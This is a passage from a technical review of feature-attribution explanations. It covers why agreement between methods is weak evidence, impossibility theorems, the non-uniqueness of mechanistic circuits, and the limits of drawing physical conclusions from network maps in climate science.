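Biologists and philosophers have argued about this kind of inference for decades. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but make different simplifications. A result that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

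The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and detection in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), arguing that we have better reason to believe in something if we can detect it in several independent ways. He also warned that robustness can be illusory. His example was a set of mathematical models whose results all seemed to show that natural selection between groups is weak, but the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to such selection.

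Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober took this objection further in their 1993 critique of Levins. If we know that one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is also true. But if all of them may be false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence for what they imply, since it may come from something the models have in common.

This objection applies to attribution methods. A user who knew that one method answered the question correctly could use that method alone. Without that knowledge, agreement between methods is good evidence only to the extent that they have nothing in common except the network and the input.

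Deliberately varying one ingredient is closer to what Levins had in mind than adding more named methods. Schlegel and Hänsch do this by comparing flood maps made with different replacements for the masked pixels, to separate lasting patterns from masking artefacts. But three of the five replacements usually looked like background, so agreement among only those three is little better evidence than a single map.

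### Judging a method by its agreement with others

Researchers have also used agreement to judge explanation methods. The best-known case concerns attention weights, the numbers some language networks use to weight the words they process. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that these weights are not explanations, partly because ranking words by attention weight gave different results from Input×Gradient and from a method that leaves out one word at a time.

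Neely and colleagues reject this kind of test. Attention had an average tau of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, but the attribution methods averaged only 0.27 with one another, and 0.11 on DistilBERT. (They left out comparisons between a method and its SHAP version, because the shared algorithm would have inflated the average.) If agreement were the standard, at most one of these methods could be close to the ideal explanation of DistilBERT. They doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, since several rankings may each describe part of what the network does.

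A method shouldn't fail a test merely because it differs from another unproven method. But low agreement doesn't show that all the rankings are faithful either. Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their large disagreement on DistilBERT means either that at least one is a poor approximation or that their settings define the values differently.

The 2021 paper gives stronger advice, recommending diagnostic tests of each method. In 2022, Neely and colleagues suggested having people check whether explanations match human intuition, possibly alongside such tests. That check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

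### Averaging explanations

Another response to disagreement is to combine the explanations into one. *MESD* (2026), which measures how fairly explanations treat different groups of people, rescales the scores from methods such as SHAP and LIME so that their sizes sum to 1, then takes a weighted average:

combined score = w₁ × (first method's score) + w₂ × (second method's score)

Averaging explanations with non-negative weights that sum to 1 is harmless if the methods are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but not if they measure different things. In the earlier investment example, the sensitivities were 1.05 and 10 and the contributions were $105,000 and $10,000. After rescaling, these become about (0.10, 0.90) and (0.91, 0.09). Their equal-weight average is about (0.50, 0.50), which wrongly suggests that the two investments matter equally. The first investment produced most of the money,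 and the next dollar would earn more in the second.

*WISCA* (2025) combines local and global scores for tabular models. It divides the local scores by the number of samples to give both kinds equal influence, even though local scores describe single predictions and global scores describe the whole model.

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) ranks the features under each method and gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. This weighting relies on the consensus argument and shares its weakness, because methods that duplicate each other also agree. Suppose two of three methods are the same computation, and each has an agreement of 0.2 with the third. A method's weight depends on its average agreement with all three, including itself. That average is 0.73 for each duplicate and 0.47 for the other method, so the duplicated computation gets 76% of the total weight,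 compared with 67% in a plain average.

To test *AGREE*, Pirie and colleagues used its combined ranks as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour predictor, assuming that better explanations would make the predictor more accurate. With local explanations and their new measure of agreement, the predictor did at least as well as with a plain average of the ranks on seven of eight datasets. With global explanations there was no real gain. Compared with using no feature weights, the local *AGREE* weights improved the predictor on only two datasets and made it worse on three. An explanation can also do well on this test by giving high ranks to features that predict the label, even if the original network didn't use them.

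*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) instead chooses weights by optimisation. The best weights differ greatly between models and between samples, and the procedure sometimes drops methods that produced a poor map. This avoids giving duplicate methods extra weight because they agree, but the result is only as good as the quality measure being optimised.

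*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes the independence assumption explicit. It uses language models to extract the majority interpretation from many explanations, and argues that these are independent and nearly optimal, so a larger set leaves less room for error. But the explanations all come from the same procedure, run with different starting templates and different features left out. The majority view stops changing as the set grows, which would also happen if all the explanations shared a bias.

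Other work combines explanations across models. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) does so for several kinds of classifier, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores how consistently models with matching predictions reflect the signal in the data. Agreement across models can be good evidence about the data, but it is weaker evidence about any one network, which may rely on a feature the other models don't need.

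### Training networks so that explanations agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) change the network instead of the explanations. Their training objective rewards both accurate predictions and a high correlation between the network's Gradient and Integrated Gradients scores. A parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets the weight on agreement. They tested small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each.

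With λ = 0.5, the pairwise rank agreement between the two methods on California housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models.

The researchers worried that the explanations might agree only because they had become uninformative, so they added random features with no predictive value. Under LIME, at least one of these features ranked in the top five in 11.8% of the electricity explanations after normal training and in 9.1% after agreement training. For SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. The explanations therefore don't agree merely because they became uninformative, but the useful features may still be in the wrong order.

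The training changes the network, which changes the maps. The formulas for Gradient and Integrated Gradients stay the same, so different scores for the same input mean that the network computes a different function. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this by fitting linear models to the network's output on flat slices through the data. The fit improved as λ increased, so the networks had become closer to linear.

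Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made networks similarly close to linear but hardly improved agreement, so near-linearity alone was not enough to make the methods agree. One possible reason is that sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear network.

Training for agreement could be useful to a bank that has yet to build its model and would accept slightly lower accuracy for explanations that depend less on the choice of method. A scientist can't use it to find out which explanation of an existing network was right, because retraining replaces that network with another. The resulting agreement is also poor evidence for the consensus argument, because the network was trained to make the methods agree.

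*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) criticizes both combining explanations and training for agreement for assuming that consensus is always desirable and achievable. It proposes choosing an architecture whose explanations are stable under several methods. In its tests of image networks, stability varied by 1.3% between methods for DenseNet201 but fell by 17.3% for InceptionV3. That may be a good reason to choose DenseNet201 for a new system, but stable explanations can still be wrong.

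### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is often easier to use than agreement. Schlegel and Hänsch infer from Krishna and colleagues' work that strong disagreement is a reason not to trust a single explanation without further checks, while methods that agree may all be wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend finding the source of a disagreement before drawing conclusions from it. The first step in their protocol is to check that both methods explain the same output and score features at the same level of detail, such as pixels or segments. The next is to compare how the methods define the output when features are absent.

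The meaning of a disagreement depends on how closely related the methods are. If Gradient and KernelSHAP differ, both may be right, but if two approximations of the same Shapley values conflict, at least one must be wrong. If the z rule and Input×Gradient differ in a ReLU network, there is probably a mistake in the code or the settings. A duplicate method is therefore an easy way to check the software, although it adds nothing to a vote.

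## What an explanation can establish about the network

Scientists usually want to use a method's scores for a prediction to conclude something about the network's behaviour, such as whether a warmer patch of ocean would raise the forecast. Even if the scores are computed exactly, they may not be enough to determine this. The function g(x) = x and the earlier curve h(x) = x(3 − x) both output 2 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so x contributes 2 to each. But if x increases to 2.1, g rises to 2.1 while h falls to 1.89.

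With one feature, completeness alone fixes the contribution at 2, so no complete method can tell these functions apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for any number of features.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a test between two hypotheses. The user asks how the output depends on one feature within some distance of its present value, and considers two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". After seeing the explanation's scores, the user picks one, by coin toss if need be. Let p₁ be the lowest chance of a correct answer for any network with the first behaviour, and p₂ the same for the second. A user who is always right has p₁ + p₂ = 2. A user who ignores the explanation has a total of 1, whether by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or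 by always giving the first answer (1 + 0).

The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as before, except that the baseline can also be many inputs, whose outputs are averaged.
- **Linearity:** if the network computes a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the score that the method would give it for f_j alone.

Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values have both. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

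- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The networks that the user considers possible include functions that show either behaviour within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can compute any continuous function made of straight pieces.

Under these conditions p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, so the scores need not help at all.

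The proof constructs two functions with different behaviour and the same score. Suppose the input is x = 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about values between 1.5 and 2.5. In this range, one function equals 4 − x and falls, while the other equals x and rises. Between 0 and 1.5 they can do anything, so a straight line can connect each to any output at the baseline. A slope of −19/3 for the falling function and −7 for the rising one makes both output 12 at x = 0. Both output 2 at x = 2, so both get a score of −10. Other slopes would give both a score of zero, or of a thousand. If there are more features, the same function can be one term of a sum, and linearity keeps the other terms from affecting its score.

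So raising a feature with a positive contribution may not raise the output, and the network may still use a feature whose contribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because a trial either has a rule or doesn't, and the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But the inference is still unsafe. If dropping one rule raises the risk by 0.1 when a second rule is in force and lowers it by 0.1 when the second rule isn't, the Shapley value averages the two effects to zero.

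This failure concerns the range around the input, whereas the failure in Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem may be far from the input.

A feature's contribution can have the opposite sign to the slope even when the function is drawn at random rather than chosen as a worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens at least a quarter of the time for a range of very simple functions and baselines. One such function is ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the contribution is 0.4a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

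### Experiments on trained networks

To test whether training makes real networks better behaved, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three contained small images. The classifiers' average accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% across the datasets.

For 20 test cases per network, the researchers varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the true answers to two questions:

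- Does raising the feature give a higher output than lowering it?
- Does the output vary unusually strongly with the feature?

They then tried to answer both from the attribution scores alone, using 40 different thresholds. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are simpler, so a slope remains a good guide to their behavior over a longer distance. They report the results as curves of true against false positives, without a summary number for each method.

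Part of the failure on the first question probably comes from the test itself, which treated a score above the threshold as a prediction that raising the feature raises the output. A contribution changes sign when the feature falls below its baseline, so with the average as the baseline, the test would get the sign wrong about half the time even for a linear network. For a linear network, dividing each contribution by the feature's value minus its baseline would fix this. So would setting the baseline to each feature's minimum, because no value can lie below it. Integrated Gradients did generally do better with the minimum than with the average.

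This can't be the whole reason, because results with the minimum were also often close to guessing, and the second question doesn't involve signs. Still, the experiments are better evidence against reading contributions as sensitivities than against contributions themselves.

### What the theorem leaves open

Every complete method gives x a score of 2 for both g and h. These scores correctly compare the output with the baseline, but they can't show whether the output is rising. Since the methods agree here, the theorem doesn't prove that methods must disagree.

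The result does not apply to linear models because they violate the second assumption. If a user knows the network is linear, a contribution of 2 at a distance of 2 from the baseline means the slope is 1 everywhere, which rules out h.

Gradient is also exempt, because it isn't complete. Its scores for g and h at x = 2 are 1 and −1, which correctly show the effect of a small enough change. How small the change must be depends on the network and can't be determined from the slope alone. For h, the slope of −1 at x = 2 is a good guide to the output at 2.1 but gives no information about the peak at 1.5.

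### Asking the network directly

A single run of the network at x = 2.1 distinguishes g from h. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the network on changed inputs until you have the answer.

They work out the cost for the question of whether a group of k features matters at all. Suppose the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the features can each increase by up to δ, and the user cares about a rise in output of at least ε. If the output rises by ε at some point, it must also have risen at every point within ε/L of it. These points form a cube with sides of 2ε/L, and n random queries hit the cube at least once with probability

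1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵏ)ⁿ

If the network ignores the features, no query will show a change, so there are no false alarms. In the paper's example, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, so each query lands in the cube with probability 0.4ᵏ.

| Features changed together | Runs needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 10 | About 22,000 |
| 20 | About 210 million |

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the whole cube lies inside the tested range. If the output rises only near a corner of the range, the part of the cube inside the range can be half as wide in every direction, and ten features would take about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the inputs are chosen.

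A blind search over thousands of grid points is therefore infeasible, but most scientific questions are narrower. To find out how the network's prediction changes if a whole region warms by one degree, a scientist needs only two runs, with and without the warming. The answer is faithful to the network because it comes directly from the network's output, but it may be of little interest if the changed map could never occur. Attribution maps can still suggest which regions to test.

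### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the functions the network might compute, and so narrows down what the network could do on other inputs.

More exactly, some of the functions that the user thinks possible fit the prediction, and some of those also fit the explanation. On a random sample of inputs, there must be some chance that a function in the first group has outputs that no function in the second group can match. This condition is easy to meet, because restricting the outputs in one tiny region is enough.

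Common methods fail to meet this standard when the user knows too little about the network. Günther and colleagues study Gradient, interventional Shapley values, and two kinds of explanation for classifiers, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above $50,000 and no defaults", together with the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same class as the input being explained. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class.

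| Explanation | Uninformative if the function could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | There are limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or every input satisfying the rule gets the same class |
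| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the counterfactual is the nearest input with a different class |

Software for finding counterfactuals rarely guarantees that the result is the nearest one.

The result for Gradient is consistent with that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because a slope describes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, and the other inputs in a dataset lie outside it. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11, so the slope at one point does not reveal whether the function generally rises or falls.

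We can conclude much more from the slope at one input if we know how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most 2 per unit of x, a slope of −1 at x = 2 guarantees that the output falls throughout the interval from x = 1.5 to x = 2.5. Without such a limit, the output might fall only over an arbitrarily small interval around x = 2. In ReLU networks, the slope jumps where neurons switch on or off, so no such limit applies everywhere. But Günther and colleagues show that the slope only needs to be stable around the input.

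The result for Shapley values is more surprising because it holds even when the network is a sum of one-feature functions, provided each function can be a tree of any depth. For such a network, Shapley values give each feature's exact contribution relative to that feature's average contribution. But they depend only on the network's average output and its outputs for inputs that exactly match the explained input on at least one feature. When features are continuous, other inputs in the dataset will almost never match it on any feature, so the network could output anything for them.

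Collecting explanations for more inputs doesn't establish how a network behaves on other inputs, because a sufficiently flexible function can match any finite number of explanations and still behave arbitrarily elsewhere. The same limit applies to a scientist who averages hundreds of maps to learn a network's general strategy.

The main weakness of these results is that they count a function as ruled out only if the explanation makes it impossible. Training presumably makes some functions far more likely than others, so a user may reasonably draw probable conclusions from an explanation that Günther and colleagues would call uninformative. They leave this case to future work, limit their framework to tabular data, and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. The results matter most when someone needs a guarantee, such as an applicant contesting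 a loan decision. The bank could give the applicant a bound on how quickly the model's output can change, along with the explanation.

### Looking inside the network

So far this report has treated the network as a function from inputs to outputs, but anyone who has the weights can also examine the neurons inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a network runs and the neurons that carry it out. If there were only one such account, it might settle what the network is doing.

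Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Even this simple task has several possible algorithms. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the answers.

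The researchers followed the two main strategies in the field. One starts by finding circuits, parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tested each possible part on its own and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each remaining neuron.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test a match, the researchers replaced an intermediate value in the algorithm with its value for a different input, and replaced the neurons' activations with their activations for that same input. The match is perfect only if the algorithm and the network give the same output after every such swap.

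Both strategies produced far too many perfect explanations. In the XOR network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The researchers tried only two algorithms by the second strategy, but both passed, with 159 different placements between them. They then trained many more networks on various logic gates:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
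|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

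Many of the circuits probably differ by only a few connections, so the totals overstate how varied they are. But the two XOR algorithms are different, and the tests gave no basis for choosing between them.

There is some evidence that the problem extends to language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He selected 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, for example from Scar to Simba, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some of the questions where all 12 together changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This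 was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It seemed to happen more when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

Two such subsets don't contradict each other, because either can be enough. The mistake would be to find one and call it *the* mechanism.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of replacement value also matters inside the network. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons did much the same thing for every question, so the model needed them, but they apparently held no information about the particular city.

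### Stricter tests or several explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers should demand more of an explanation or accept that there are several. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. They think a fuller use of causal abstraction might help. This theory, from which the swapping test derives, defines when a simple algorithm faithfully summarizes a more complicated system. The full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network, and requires researchers to justify leaving any part out.

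However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper also reports perfect scores on the swapping test for language models that had random weights and so couldn't do the task. Allowing only linear translations prevents this, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which isn't always true. As with Shapley values and slopes, the explanation is informative only if we assume that the network is simple in a particular way.

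Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, and that a faithful explanation must match the network's activity at every layer as well as its output. This is compatible with the counts from Méloux and colleagues, because those show only that existing tests fail to pick out a single explanation. But the more closely an explanation has to follow every layer, the closer it comes to copying the network, which nobody can understand. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), therefore includes simplicity among the virtues of a good explanation, along with faithfulness and falsifiability.

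The alternative is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

Accepting several explanations is the better choice for a scientist interested in the decision strategy. For XOR, the strategy is a table with four rows, which both algorithms reproduce. Someone who plans to edit the neurons needs to know more, because the two algorithms can imply different results for the same edit. If two explanations imply different results for an input or an edit, the scientist can test that input or edit on the network and discard the explanation that was wrong.

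## From the network to the physical system

Running a network on changed inputs can show that it relies on a patch of ocean. Even if the explanation is faithful and the network is accurate, this doesn't show that the patch drives the weather or climate, which is what scientists often want to conclude.

*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Labe and Barnes's finding that their network for dating temperature maps relied heavily on the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. The network can use temperatures in these regions to identify the decade, even though they don't determine what decade it is.

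The mistake is easier to make when the output is something the ocean could plausibly affect. Suppose the tropical Pacific affects both a region's winter rainfall and the temperature of a patch of the Indian Ocean, but the patch doesn't affect the rainfall. A network that receives only Indian Ocean temperatures can still forecast the rainfall well, because a warm patch usually means a warm Pacific. A faithful map would highlight the patch, and raising its temperature in the input would change the forecast. But if the real patch warmed while the Pacific stayed the same, the rainfall would not change.

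In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) make the same distinction for wildfires. A link between vegetation and the loss of buildings can help identify places at risk, but it does not prove that changing the vegetation alone would change the losses as the model predicts. They reviewed 137 studies of floods, fires and other hazards, 27 of which used explanation methods.

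### Two grid points that always vary together

The problem can arise even without a hidden cause. Suppose two grid points always have the same temperature anomaly, and the outcome always equals that anomaly. At least three networks predict the outcome perfectly. The table shows each grid point's contribution in these networks when both anomalies are 1 and the baseline is zero.

| Network computes | Output | Contributions | Output if only the first point warms to 2 |
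|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (½, ½) | 1.5 |

Correlation can make a single network harder to explain, but here all three explanations are exactly right about the networks. They still can't show whether the outcome depends on the first point, the second, both, or something else that drives them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the networks' predictions differ only when the values at the two points differ. Those values could differ in a warmer climate if, say, an ocean current moved.

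Real grid points rarely match perfectly, so the data contain some information about which one matters, but often not much. If the outcome equals the first point's anomaly and the two points have a correlation of 0.99, a network that uses only the second point can still account for 0.99², or 98%, of the outcome's variance.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues show how this affects trained networks in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021). They generated 1,000 examples with four features. The first two had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles in the formula for the target. The third mattered less, and the fourth had no effect. They trained five networks of the same design, and each accounted for 98% to 99% of the variance in test data.

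The researchers then explained the networks' predictions for an input where all four features had the same value. The explanations attributed more to the second feature than to the first for four networks, and less for the other, which was the second most accurate of the five. Averaging the networks gave contributions of 4.65 for the second feature and 3.90 for the first, so a scientist who saw only the average would rank the second feature above the first, although the two contribute equally.

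### The collinearity theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no better way of ranking features can solve this problem when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. It concerns rankings of importance for a whole model, rather than for one prediction, and defines three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's own scores do.
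- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever model the training produces.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This has nothing to do with contributions that sum to the output.)

The theorem assumes that training can produce two models that score a pair of features, A and B, in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the model that scores B higher. But a ranking faithful to that model must put B first, which is a contradiction. Putting B first leads to the same contradiction with the other model.

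The proof's assumption holds if A and B are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the connections from the two inputs then turns a network that favours A into an equally accurate network that favours B. The networks that compute x₁ and x₂ are such a pair.

A user therefore has to give up one of the properties:

- Without stability, each model gets its own ranking. For two interchangeable features, two independently trained models will disagree about the order half the time.
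- Without faithfulness, everybody can use one fixed ranking, but it is wrong about half the models for each interchangeable pair.
- Without completeness, the ranking can leave such features tied.

The paper recommends allowing ties between features, which it finds by training many models and averaging their scores. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated pairs changed order from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averages are rarely exactly equal, so the paper uses a statistical test to decide which features to treat as tied.

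The evidence on how often this matters is mixed. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. But correlated features can still have a stable order when their effects differ. At a correlation of 0.7, the order stopped changing once the true effects differed by 0.2. At 0.9, with the same difference, the order changed 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another, so it is unclear how large a difference is enough.

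The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of features for a single network. It matters to a scientist who treats the ranking as a finding about the climate, because such a finding shouldn't change when somebody retrains the network. Averaging over many networks will give two matching grid points about half the credit each, even if only the first affects the outcome, so a tie isn't a physical finding either.

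### Same predictions from different types of model

Choosing a different type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares SHAP scores from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, using only the test cases that all five models put in the same class (about 68% on average). For each case, it calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the scores of every pair of models. Of the 93,510 correlations, 35.4% were below 0.5.

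| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 0.676 |
| Tree-based model and logistic regression | 0.415 |
| Two neural networks (separate experiment) | 0.552 |
| Neural network and tree-based model (separate experiment) | 0.509 |

In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' three most important features were not the same. For example, XGBoost (a tree-based model) and logistic regression predicted the same income class for each of 200 people in census data, but the top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. A social scientist could therefore explain income quite differently depending on which model they used.

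However, the study counted two models as making the same prediction if they chose the same class. A model that gives a probability of 51% and one that gives 99% therefore count as agreeing, although the outputs to be explained differ. The study also used different algorithms to calculate SHAP values for trees and for logistic regression, which may have added to the gap.

The paper argues that the type of model is the main cause, partly because XGBoost's explanations had a correlation of 1.000 with those of XGBoost retrained with a new random seed. This control is weak because the study used default settings, under which XGBoost doesn't sample cases or features at random, so a new seed probably produced the same model. The neural networks are more informative, since the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of the comparisons between two of them. That is a serious problem for anyone who draws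 physical conclusions from one trained network, although the figure comes from tabular data and may differ for maps.

### Keeping only what all good models share

Laberge and colleagues suggest making only those claims on which every good model agrees. Their procedure for explaining a prediction is:

1. Choose the largest error that a model can have and still count as good.
2. Keep a feature only if all good models give its contribution the same sign.
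3. Put one feature above another only if all good models do.

The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs are not ranked against each other. For the five networks, it ranks the first and second features above the third but does not rank the first two against each other. It omits the fourth feature because its sign differed across the networks.

The same approach gave useful results on house prices. For one expensive house, every good model ranked material quality first, but the order of three features describing the building's size varied between models. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model but raised it in some of the other good models, so the explanation left it out.

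One reason to require unanimity, even though it means discarding a claim when one model in 1,000 disagrees, is that majority votes can produce contradictory rankings. If three models rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Laberge and colleagues also argue that a claim is in doubt if even one model that predicts as well as the others contradicts it. This is persuasive when the aim is to learn about the world, because the data give no reason to prefer the majority.

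The main limitation is that the procedure has to cover all good models, including ones nobody has trained. Laberge and colleagues worked out how to do this for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but they think there may be too many good neural networks to cover. They suggest training a few networks that are as different as possible instead. Agreement among these is weaker evidence, because another good network might disagree. The choice of error limit is also somewhat arbitrary, and fewer claims hold under a looser limit.

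Even if all good models truly agreed, that wouldn't establish a cause, because any good model that receives only Indian Ocean temperatures would have to use the patch that varies with the Pacific.

### Physical hypotheses and interpretable models

Many geoscientists are nevertheless optimistic about learning physics from explanations. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) notes that understanding often matters more than accuracy in climate physics, and lists physical insight as a benefit of explaining a network. Bommer and colleagues also expect explanations of accurate networks to give new insights into physical processes. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (2024) cites Gordon, Barnes and Hurrell, who used neural networks to detect early signs in the ocean that indicate when the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow swing in Pacific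 temperatures, is predictable.

This is a sensible use of explanations if scientists treat the result as a hypothesis. A map that highlights an unexpected region gives them somewhere to look, and a wrong lead wastes only the time needed to check it. The risk is that they accept a plausible story without checking it. *Explainable AI* (2026), which supports using explanations for scientific discovery, warns that justifications produced after training can create a false sense of understanding.

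O'Loughlin and colleagues are more critical. They distinguish between three levels of understanding:

- **Instrumental understanding** is knowing how well a model performs.
- **Statistical understanding** is knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs.
- **Component-level understanding** is knowing which parts of the model cause its successes or errors.

Higgs and colleagues describe post-hoc explanation methods as approximating relationships between inputs and outputs without exposing a model's internal structure. O'Loughlin and colleagues similarly argue that these methods provide only statistical understanding, so they want climate scientists to build networks with parts whose function is known. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

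One of their examples comes from Beucler and colleagues, who trained networks to imitate convection, the rising of warm air that forms many clouds. One network had layers that forced it to obey conservation laws, such as conservation of energy. A network without such constraints was more accurate in the climate it was trained on, but less accurate in a climate 4°C warmer. Researchers know why the first network conserves energy because they can point to the layer responsible. But a third network, which had only a training penalty for breaking the laws, also did well in the warmer climate. So the layers made the network easier to understand but weren't necessary for it to perform well in the warmer climate.

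Interpretable models don't by themselves justify conclusions about the physical system, though. The three networks for the matching grid points are linear models with two weights each, which anyone can read, but they still differ on which point matters. Interpretability removes doubt about what a model computes. It helps us understand the physics only when there is independent evidence for what was built into the model, as there is for the conservation of energy.

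### What would count as physical evidence

A scientist who wants to know whether a highlighted region matters physically can begin by training more networks, with new starting weights and different architectures. If the region disappears from the maps, the original finding was probably specific to one network. The scientist can also train networks without the region. If accuracy falls, the region contains information that the rest of the input lacks. If accuracy stays the same, other points can supply the information needed for the prediction, as either of the two matching grid points could.

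The Indian Ocean patch would pass these tests because it is a real sign of rainfall. Independent data provide a harder test, especially if they come from a place or period in which the patch and the Pacific vary separately. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test cases doesn't provide this harder test, because both parts have the same correlations. Farajpoor and Narimani found that the main test was a random split in 48 of the 137 hazard studies, new events in 31, new regions in 25 and new sensors in two, with some studies using more than one. Failure on new data shows that a relationship isn't general, but a relationship that holds may still be due to a common cause.

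The most direct test is to run two sets of climate model simulations that differ only in the temperature of the highlighted region and see whether the outcome changes. Warming the Indian Ocean patch while holding the Pacific fixed would leave the rainfall unchanged, provided the climate model represents both regions correctly. The same kind of experiment can separate the effects of two grid points that always vary together in the observations.

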